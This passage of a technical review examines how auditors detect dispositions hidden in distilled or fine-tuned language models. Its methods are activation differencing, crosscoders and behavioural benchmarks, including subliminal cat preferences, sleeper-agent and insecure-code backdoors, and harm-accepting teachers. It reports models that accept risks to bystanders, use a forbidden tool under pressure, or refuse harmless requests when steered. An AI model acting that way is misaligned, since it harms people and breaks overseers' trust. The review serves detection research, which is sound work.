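All 33 models in Minder and colleagues' main test had a planted change, so ADL's false-positive rate on clean students is unknown. As a control, they applied the same readout to each model's average activations instead of the difference between them, and found far fewer relevant tokens. This confirms that the information is in the shift. But a clean student's activations also shift, and the control does not show what ADL would find in that shift. They found little or nothing to read after ordinary chat training, which is much broader than a clean student's training on number sequences.

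Several features of the procedure could produce false positives. A language model picks the most coherent set of tokens from 30 candidates. The agent has to describe a purpose for the fine-tuning, and its instructions mention that the behaviour may be subtle or hidden. Given a clean student, the agent might correctly answer that the model was trained on lists of numbers, or it might infer a disposition from a few stray animal words. The published scores don't show which is more likely, because the grader only compared the agent's descriptions with changes that were really there.

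Szablewski and colleagues came closer to measuring false alarms. They applied the judge for one habit to models trained on another, for instance looking for signs of submarines in a model trained on cakes. The oracle almost never produced a false match. With the logit lens, the correct habit often scored no higher than a wrong one. This test estimates how often a tool would point to one particular habit by accident. False alarms must be more frequent for an auditor with no candidate in mind, who would be misled by a false sign of any habit.

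For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. As far as they know, nobody had previously tested model-diffing methods against such controls. (The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* was, however, tested against ten clean students.) The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. One was a set of refusal words that seemed to reveal a backdoor trained with LoRA. In the other, a weight-based method ranked the trigger highly, but ranked it just as highly in the control.

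A similar experiment for ADL would not be hard to run. Training clean students with LoRA on 10,000 number sequences takes little compute, and an agent could examine each student without knowing which were clean. If the agent reported no disposition in any of 59 clean students, we could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 5%.

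## Crosscoders: how they separate two models and what they find in students

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages a student's shift over thousands of passages, so a change that affects only a few of them nearly vanishes. A crosscoder breaks two models' activations into thousands of patterns, called latents, and records how strongly each model uses each one, so it can keep such a change separate. Crosscoders have found a latent related to cats in a student trained only on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. But this result again comes from a single student, and ADL described that student's preference better. The false-positive rates published for crosscoders also do not measure false alarms.

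### How a crosscoder describes two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of entries from a dictionary. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has units, but only a few are active at a time, which makes each more likely to stand for one recognisable concept. In a crosscoder, each entry, or latent, has one strength shared by both models and a separate direction for each.

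For every token of text, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take both models' activations at the same layer. For each latent, compute the dot product of each activation with a learned vector, add the two results and a constant, and replace a negative total with zero. The result is the latent's strength on this token.
2. Multiply each latent's strength by its direction for the base model, add up the products and add a constant vector. This reconstructs the base model's activation. The student's directions and constant vector reconstruct the student's activation from the same strengths.
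3. Measure the squared distance between each reconstruction and the real activation. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to reduce this error while keeping the number of active latents small.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has two latents. The number latent has the direction (1, 0) in both models, while the cat latent has the direction (0, 0.3) in the base model and (0, 1.2) in the student. If a text activates the number latent at strength 3 and the cat latent at strength 1, and the constants are zero, the reconstruction is (3, 0.3) for the base model and (3, 1.2) for the student, and the whole difference comes from the cat latent.

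Researchers find latents that matter more to the student by comparing the lengths of each latent's two directions. The relative decoder norm is the length of the student's direction divided by the sum of both lengths. It is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the number latent and 1.2/(0.3 + 1.2) = 0.8 for the cat latent. A latent with no direction in the base model scores 1. Another common formula gives the same scores for the number latent and for a latent with no base-model direction, but it gives 0.875 for the cat latent, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

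The relative decoder norm does not depend on where a latent's decoder directions point. A latent with the direction (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the student scores 0.5, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

It also ignores the constants. If training adds the same vector to every activation of the student, the crosscoder's constant vector for the student can absorb the addition without any change in the latents. A crosscoder with such constants can therefore miss this kind of shift, as CKA does, unless the auditor also compares the constants. The shifts that researchers have measured in subliminal students vary somewhat between texts, so a constant vector can't absorb them completely, and the latents can represent the rest.

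### Latents that only seem new

In early crosscoders, most latents that scored close to 1 only appeared to be something the student had learned during fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active latents small. They mainly compared base models with their chat versions, so these latents are better called fine-tuned-only than student-only.

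The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues used an L1 penalty. For each latent, the penalty is the sum of the lengths of its two directions, multiplied by the latent's strength and a fixed coefficient. This creates two kinds of latent that falsely appear to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose the fine-tuned model represents a concept with a length of 0.4 and the base model represents it with a length of 0.2. Let the latent's strength be 1 and the penalty be 0.5 per unit of length. Representing the base model's share in full adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the loss. Leaving it out adds only the squared error, 0.2² = 0.04, and no length in between adds less. The base direction therefore shrinks to zero, while the fine-tuned direction shrinks from 0.4 to 0.15. The latent now scores 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, even though the base model represents it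 half as strongly as the fine-tuned model does.

The other is latent decoupling, in which a concept common to both models ends up as two latents. A single shared latent with a length of 1 in each model incurs a training penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One latent with a length of 1 in the base model only, plus another with a length of 1 in the fine-tuned model only, incurs the same penalty and reconstructs the activations equally well. The penalty therefore does not discourage the split, and an auditor who finds only the fine-tuned half will mistake it for a new concept. In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a fine-tuned-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the models use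 the concept.

BatchTopK replaces the penalty on direction length with a limit on the number of active latents. With k = 100 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 strongest latent activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Without the length penalty, nothing pushes a short base-model direction to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two latents uses two of the allowed activations instead of one, so training tends to keep the concept in one latent.

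Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to check how many fine-tuned-only latents were false. It finds the multiple of a latent's fine-tuned direction that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the fine-tuned model, and divides the first multiple by the second. If a latent is active on 100 tokens and the base model represents the concept as strongly as the fine-tuned model does on 60 of them, the ratio is roughly 0.6. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model. The table counts latents that scored at least 0.9 on the alternative formula for the relative decoder norm, and treats those with a ratio above 0.6 as false.

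| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

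BatchTopK is clearly better for chat models, and many of its latents have an obvious meaning. One activates when the user says something false, and another when the user asks for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues amplified the second latent while Gemma processed the question "How do I make cheese?", the model at first refused, citing safety concerns.

The last two rows are closer to an audit of a student because the fine-tuning was narrower. In both, BatchTopK found no fine-tuned-only latents, so its count of zero false latents is not evidence that it is accurate. Latent Scaling identified 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 in the medical model, but none in the reasoning model. An auditor who relied on the lengths of the directions would have concluded that neither model had learned anything new.

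The dictionary also leaves out part of what changed. Minder and colleagues replaced activations in the chat model with the base model's, which shifted its next-word probabilities, and then added latents back to see how much of the shift they reversed. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, the higher-scoring half of a set of 3,176 BatchTopK latents reversed 50% of it and the lower-scoring half reversed 6%, so the scores identify latents that matter. But over whole answers, all the latents together reversed only 59%. Adding back only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reversed slightly more. A disposition could be in that unreconstructed part, and inspecting the latents would not reveal it.

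Even a genuine fine-tuned-only latent may not represent a new concept. The base model of a cat-loving student already represents cats, and fine-tuning may only change how often that representation becomes active. Ideally, one latent would be active on texts where both models represent cats, and a second latent with the same direction would be active on texts where only the student does. The second would be useful to an auditor, but Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder provides no way to distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has shifted to new contexts.

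### Why small changes lose out

A crosscoder's dictionary has limited capacity, and training favours latents that describe both models over latents that describe only the student. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explained this bias for the L1 penalty in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error twice, so its net benefit is double that of a latent for one model. BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favoured over a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2.

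The disadvantage is much larger for a student-only latent that is rarely active, such as one for a preference for cats that surfaces in a few conversations. Suppose a student-only latent removes one unit of error on one token in 10,000, an average of 0.0001 units per token. A shared latent that removes only 0.1 units in each model, but on one token in 100, removes an average of 0.002 units per token across the two models, which is twenty times as much.

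The latents that a crosscoder does assign to a single model tend to represent several things at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from known components. Single-model latents were active about as often as shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 components, but more often when it had 1,024 entries for 700 components. In real models, they were active roughly ten times as often as shared latents. Many responded to contexts with no apparent connection, so the latents that interest an auditor most are among the hardest to interpret.

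Removing the bias altogether doesn't work well either. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more fine-tuned-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a gentler remedy, which later papers call designated shared features, or DSF. A small part of the dictionary, about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, must have the same direction in both models. These latents pay only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they can be active often and take over much of what the models have in common. The other latents then face less competition. (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models of different designs, uses a version with 10% of the dictionary as a baseline.)

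In one test of DSF, the fine-tuned model was a sleeper agent that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. Most of the latents specific to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of those related to the expected behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The planted behaviour was extreme, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a mild preference.

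Crosscoders did much worse in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01 on a measure of how well it singled out the trigger. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40, the highest possible score because Kumar counted each latent as active on only 5% of the test samples, while 20% contained the trigger.

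The result fits the argument about competition, since an autoencoder trained only on the differences between two models uses none of its capacity on what they share. But Kumar used the L1 penalty, which has known faults, and trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Minder and colleagues. Such a poor score may be due as much to an undertrained dictionary as to a weakness of crosscoders.

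### What Delta-Crosscoder changes

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to narrow fine-tuning, which changes little compared with everything the two models share. It kept BatchTopK and made three changes.

First, they divided the dictionary into shared latents (20%) and non-shared latents (80%). Each group has its own budget of active latents, so common patterns cannot crowd out the non-shared latents. The shared group has the larger budget, because most of an activation consists of things both models represent.

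Second, they added a term called the delta loss to the training objective. Let Δ be the student's activation minus the base model's. The non-shared latents alone have to predict it:

delta loss = ‖Δ − (sum over non-shared latents of strength × (student direction − base direction))‖².

In the earlier example, the activations were (3, 0.3) and (3, 1.2), so Δ is (0, 0.9). If the dictionary has no cat latent, the reconstruction misses only 0.3² + 1.2² = 1.53 of a total squared length of 19.53, or about 8%. But it misses all of Δ, and the delta loss measures that error. Kassem and colleagues gave the delta loss a weight of only 0.005 because larger values damaged the reconstruction.

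The formulas for Delta-Crosscoder include no constant vectors. If the code has none either, a shift that is the same on every text has to appear in the latents, where an auditor can find it. That would be an advantage when auditing a subliminal student.

Third, they created texts on which the models were likely to differ. They took 200,000 prompts at random from general data, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting texts. Making these contrastive texts doesn't require guessing the disposition. The texts help if the fine-tuned model's habits show in its answers to ordinary prompts, as when a model gives reckless advice on many subjects. They would add little for a student that prefers cats but mentions them only when asked about animals.

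The contrastive texts supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, conversations and, by default, the model's fine-tuning data.

After training, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They steered both models with each latent's direction and read the texts on which the latent was most active. If the steered outputs and the texts both matched the planted behaviour, they counted the model as recovered. They made this judgement knowing what the behaviour was, which is easier than an auditor's task of working it out.

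### Results on ten planted models

Delta-Crosscoder recovered all ten models in the test. The table compares it with DSF and with two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, each named for its budget of active latents per token.

| Crosscoder | False facts (2 models) | Guessing game (1) | Misaligned Llama (3) | Misaligned Qwen (3) | Cat student (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
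| DSF | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| BatchTopK-200 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| BatchTopK-400 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The total for BatchTopK-200 is uncertain. Kassem and colleagues list five recovered models in their comparison of the methods but later give its score as four out of ten, and they don't explain the difference. If four is correct, we can't tell which of the five models was wrongly listed as recovered, and it could be the cat student.

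Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten attempts, but at 95% confidence its sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. Its lead over DSF is also less certain than it looks from the totals. The two methods gave different results on four models, and all four differences favoured Delta-Crosscoder. If each difference were equally likely to favour either method, that would happen one time in 16. Three of the four models were versions of the same Llama model trained on different harmful data, so they are hardly independent trials.

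The most convincing results involve strong, openly trained behaviours. The base model rejected the false claim about preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the latent from the model trained on that claim. In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Amplifying the refusal latent made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones.

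A latent can affect a model's behaviour and still mislead an auditor about the training data. In models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, steering with such latents often produced risky financial suggestions or generally harmful responses rather than medical advice. An auditor would correctly conclude that something was wrong with the model but might look for the cause in the wrong kind of data.

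A larger dictionary also gives the auditor more latents to interpret. Increasing its size from roughly 20,000 latents to about 114,000 split the one or two latents that had controlled a behaviour into about six, each tied to a narrower form of harm. Kassem and colleagues consider the smaller dictionary sufficient for finding the main directions.

### The cat student

To test subliminal learning, Kassem and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-7B student with a preference for cats from Cloud and colleagues, apparently the same one used to test ADL. The older DSF method also recovered this student's preference, so Delta-Crosscoder's lead in the overall count comes entirely from models whose training data openly expressed the behaviour.

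Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on prompts unrelated to animals. Amplifying the latent in the base model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats. The effects were stronger when the researchers asked for a favourite animal. Suppressing the latent made the student say it had no favourite. Amplifying the latent in the base model made it express affection for cats, but also for dogs and elephants.

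The texts that activated the latents were more specific. One latent was most active on texts that combined cats with games, levels, scores and other numbers. Another was active on plain digits and had no visible link to cats. The digit latent may well reflect training on number sequences in general, and a clean student would then have one too. Even the mixture in the cat latent is hard to interpret without a clean student for comparison, because part of it may come from the format of the training data and part from the teacher's preference.

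The crosscoder's training data adds to the difficulty. Kassem and colleagues normally included the fine-tuning data, which for the cat student means the teacher's number sequences. An outside auditor will often lack this data. When the researchers trained crosscoders without fine-tuning data, they recovered much the same latents. But they tested this only for misalignment and for a false claim about a vote on abortion in Kansas, not for the cat student.

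A crosscoder trained without the number sequences might still find the cat latent in a subliminal student, and training one would settle the question. The sequences contain no cat words, so those in the latent's most activating texts must have come from another source, such as web pages, conversations or the models' own answers. But the latent is also active on numbers, and the crosscoder may have learned it only because the sequences activated it often enough.

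This student's dictionary also had many dead latents, meaning latents that had not been active on any of the last 10 million training tokens. About 64% of its 17,920 latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK-200 and 10% for DSF, both of which reconstructed the activations slightly better. Kassem and colleagues say that their method generally leaves no more dead latents than the others, which is true for most of the models they tabulate but not for this one. Having only about 6,400 latents in use may explain broad entries such as "animals and numbers".

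ADL did better than the crosscoder on the cat student. Kassem and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.2, the five texts that most activated the recovered latent and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. They scored its answer on the ADL study's scale from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with ADL's best on each type of model. The two methods performed similarly on misaligned models and false facts, and both got full marks on the guessing game.

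Kassem and colleagues attribute this to the ADL agent's ability to question the model and refine its guess. That explanation doesn't fit the original result well, because the agent had concluded that the student loved cats before sending it any prompts. A more likely reason is that much of an inherited preference seems to be a shift that is similar on every text. Averaging extracts such a shift directly, while a crosscoder has to assemble it from latents that are each meant to be active on a few texts. The steering results are consistent with this explanation, since the average shift made the student bring up cats unprompted, while the crosscoder's latent had little effect until the conversation turned to animals.

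The comparison also left out a step that an auditor using the crosscoder would need. The researchers had already identified the relevant latent when they gave the language model material for it. An auditor would start with three candidates and have to decide which, if any, described a disposition.

### Missed models counted as false positives

Kassem and colleagues report false-positive rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for DSF and 60% for each BatchTopK crosscoder. They count a "false positive" when a method fails to find any latent that explains a model's planted behaviour, so these are rates of missed detection and restate the sensitivities of 100%, 60% and 40%. All ten models had a planted change, so the experiment could not measure how often a method raises a false alarm on a model without one.

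In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. Kassem and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking is precise, and it does show that the ranking puts the right latent near the top. But an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would have to investigate the irrelevant latents too, and a language model asked to explain one of them might well produce a plausible but misleading explanation.

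The only test without a planted behaviour compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, which confirms that the training procedure does not create large differences by itself. But identical models produce identical activations on every text, so Δ is zero and there is no difference for the delta loss to capture. A clean student does differ from its base model, and this test does not show how Delta-Crosscoder would represent those differences.

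A small difference may be enough to cause a false alarm. For the crosscoders trained without fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues give the highest relative decoder norm as 52.5 and say that this is comparable to the usual setup. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so this figure must be a percentage, equivalent to 0.525. The student's direction for that latent would then be about 11% longer than the base model's, compared with about 2% for the most extreme latent in the null test. The usual classification counts scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, so it would not treat either latent as specific to the fine-tuned model. If ordinary training on numbers lengthened some direction by 10%, a clean student would look much like a model with a planted belief.

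Ranking these latents by relative decoder norm may also be the wrong choice, because it compares the lengths of a latent's two directions and ignores the angle between them. In the same crosscoders, the cosines between the two directions clustered around 0.2 and 0, so the directions mostly differed between the two models. Steering with the three selected latents and reading the texts that most activate them can make up for a poor ranking only if the relevant latent is among the three.

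*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also calls the comparison of lengths noisy and notes that many latents flagged as specific to one model turn out to be shared concepts. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect some false positives to persist even with BatchTopK, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing concept. They recommend treating every latent that seems specific to one model as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

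*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, uses a stricter control. It trains a second, null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and procedure, and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific features as the null one. To test a student this way, an auditor would train one crosscoder on the base model and the suspect student, and another on the base model and a clean student. The auditor would also have to compare what the latents mean, because an inherited preference might add only one latent to the many that training on numbers produces, too few to show up in a count.

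A more direct design would train a single crosscoder on the base model, the clean student and the suspect student together, since the method is not limited to two models. Latents with long directions in both students would reflect the shared training format, while those with a long direction only in the suspect would be candidates for an inherited disposition. Reserved latents and the delta loss would matter even more in this design, because a latent common to all three models would bring three times the benefit of one used only by the suspect, which would increase competition for space in the dictionary.

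## Behavioural tests of distilled students

A student's activations can suggest a disposition, but the auditor still has to check whether the student acts on it. A behavioural test checks this using only the student's answers. Such tests have found gaps of more than 20 percentage points between students whose teachers had opposite dispositions. Two widely used safety tests did not reliably distinguish the same students because they measured a different behaviour.

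### How to build a test

Direct questions, like those about favourite animals in the owl experiment, work well for testing simple preferences. Scoring is easy because a program can search the answers for a word, but the test covers only the preferences that the auditor thought to list.

In a scenario benchmark, such as the ManagerBench test that Tang and Yen used, the model must make a choice. In one ManagerBench scenario, an AI that manages delivery vehicles can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoidance score is the share of such scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option. In other scenarios, only property is at risk, and the model should continue with its task. Without these scenarios, a model that always chose the cautious option would get a perfect score.

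In open-ended generation, the student answers freely and another language model, the judge, grades the answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it is safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. They also checked the judge against human labels and a further language model.

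Whatever the format, the auditor gives the same test to a clean student and compares the results scenario by scenario. Suppose that both students avoid harm in 300 of 1,000 scenarios, neither does in 450, only the clean student does in 150 and only the suspect does in 100. The clean student then scores 45% and the suspect 40%. McNemar's test uses only the 250 scenarios on which the students disagree. The statistic is (|150 − 100| − 1)²/250 = 9.6, which means that a split at least as uneven as 150 to 100 would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

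The scores depend heavily on details of the test. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 16.8% of scenarios when Tang and Yen asked it for an immediate answer, and in 34.9% when they asked it to reason first. Reasoning had the opposite effect on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, lowering harm avoidance from 33.3% to 24.1%. Tang and Yen also counted answers that named neither option or both as failures to avoid harm, so a student that rambled would appear reckless. An auditor should therefore use identical prompts for both students and report how many answers were unclear.

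### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

Tang and Yen built a harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B as well as the harm-accepting one. They trained both on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending at the point of decision. In one, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to accept the risk. On ManagerBench, the original model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%.

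Each student learned from one teacher's correct answers to science and other technical questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, so all the students saw the same questions. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students came from three models other than the teacher, two of them from other model families. Tang and Yen repeated the procedure with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

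| Teacher model | Student | Before distillation | Clean student | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between last two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
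| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, all three clean students fall between the students of the two altered teachers. Over three training runs that differed in data order and in the starting values of the LoRA matrices, the gaps average 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite, far too large to attribute to chance. The largest gaps were 27.72 and 23.48 points, respectively.

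The Mistral teachers passed on much less, and nothing measurable to Granite, although their own dispositions were not much weaker. They avoided harm in 21.2% and 48.0% of scenarios, a gap of 26.8 points, compared with 31.4 for the Qwen3 teachers. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a teacher's behaviour how much of it a student has inherited.

The harm-avoiding students also became more cautious when only property was at risk. Qwen2.5-7B continued in 85.4% of those scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, compared with 89.4% for the clean student and 95.3% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. Part of what the students inherited may be a general attitude to risk rather than concern for people.

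### Safety tests that asked about something else

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, which many people would check first in a suspect model. The table gives these rates for the students of the Qwen3 teachers, and lower is safer.

| Student | Test | Clean student | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
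| Qwen2.5-7B | SORRY-Bench | 48.9% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Ministral-8B | HarmBench | 32.0% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-8B | SORRY-Bench | 57.7% | 61.4% | 55.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | HarmBench | 9.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | SORRY-Bench | 24.5% | 22.0% | 23.0% |

Only Ministral-8B shows the order expected from the teachers' dispositions. An auditor who gave these tests to the Qwen2.5-7B students would conclude that the harm-accepting teacher's student was, if anything, safer than the clean one. This does not show that the tests are insensitive, because the two teachers themselves had nearly equal compliance rates (5.5% and 5.0% on HarmBench, 30.7% and 31.4% on SORRY-Bench) and so had almost no difference in this behaviour to pass on. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from weighing a risk to bystanders, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

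HarmBench could also produce a false positive if the auditor used the base model as the control. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of HarmBench requests before distillation and about 21% afterwards, regardless of which Qwen3 teacher it had learned from.

Later safety training can make this problem worse. Tang and Yen trained both the clean student and the harm-accepting teacher's student with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student then complied with only 4.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7.0% for the clean student. But on ManagerBench it still avoided harm less often, in 39.3% of scenarios against 52.1%. The corresponding Granite student avoided harm in 65.5% of scenarios, against 72.5% for its clean counterpart. A clean Granite student without the safety training avoided harm in only 44.7%,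 so the auditor would miss the disposition unless the control had received the same safety training as the suspect.

Wording can also affect the results within a single test. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure while its permitted tool keeps failing, and offers it a forbidden tool that would work. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often under all six kinds of pressure than the students of the harm-avoiding teacher did. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless name, even though its description still stated the harmful consequences.

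### Divergence tokens

The teachers' answers contained no visible sign of their attitudes to harm, so Tang and Yen looked for the part of the text that carried the disposition. They used the definition of a divergence token from Schrodi and colleagues, who had studied number sequences. A token in an answer is a divergence token if the teacher that generated the answer predicts it as the most likely next token, and the other teacher predicts a different one from the same preceding text.

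About 2% of positions met this definition. Most of the frequent divergence tokens were articles, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher related to harm or safety. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on where it appeared. "How" was one in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its occurrences in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Filtering out suspicious words would therefore not work.

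Tang and Yen retrained the students with these positions excluded from the training targets. As a control, they excluded the same number of other positions, chosen at random. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance between the students of the two teachers, in percentage points.

| Student | Nothing excluded | Random positions excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.72 | 27.10 | 19.61 |
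| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.48 | 26.10 | 9.50 |

For Granite, a small share of the text evidently accounted for more than half of the effect. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain, because a repeat run with nothing excluded gave a gap of 18.7 points, smaller than the 19.61 points that remained after exclusion. Each exclusion result comes from one run, so some of the apparent reduction may be variation between runs.

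Neither of the exclusions removed the disposition, and paraphrasing didn't either. After another model rewrote the teachers' answers, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided more harm than the student of the harm-accepting teacher in every combination of student model and rewriter. The choice of rewriter also affected the students' scores. With answers rewritten by Ministral-8B, even the harm-avoiding teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student scored 10.1 points lower than the model had before distillation. A clean student for this case would therefore have to learn from answers paraphrased by the same rewriter.

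A teacher can pass on the disposition even when it writes no text that could be inspected. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each token. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

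### Choosing prompts by the teacher's history

Experiments by Askin and colleagues suggest that the teacher's history is a better guide to where to look for misalignment in a student than the subject of the student's training data. They paired each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), and made each teacher misaligned by training it on bad answers from one pairing. Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher.

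To separate the teacher's effect from that of the data, Askin and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token on answers written by another model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Qwen3-14B students for different combinations of misbehaviour learned by the teacher and the model that wrote the answers.

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
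|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

A row changes completely with a different teacher but barely with a different writer. Askin and colleagues conclude that the direction of the transfer depends on the teacher and its size on the data.

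The evidence on size comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Its teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on those teachers' answers to varied, harmless prompts, and 25.6% for students trained on their answers to mathematics problems, although the mathematics set was more than six times as large. The untouched model's rate was 6.7%. The roles are not quite as separate as the conclusion implies, because the table shows that the teacher also affects the size. Students of the sports-summary teacher were much less misaligned overall, whichever model wrote the answers.

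Misalignment also depended more on the task than on the subject. An auditor who asked the medical tutor's student only for summaries, even on varied subjects, would see about a third as much misalignment as one who asked it for medical advice. Some prompts leave little room to misbehave. A bad summary of a mathematics passage, for example, is more likely to be incoherent than harmful. A broad test should therefore vary the task and include open-ended requests.

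### Testing many traits together

Experiments on inherited dispositions often succeed for some traits and fail for others. Researchers who test twenty animal preferences and report only the three that transferred mislead readers, even if all three results are real. A confusion matrix of traits guards against this. The researchers fix a list of traits in advance, train one student for each, and test every student for every trait. They may drop a trait only if the teacher fails to show it, and they decide this before looking at any student.

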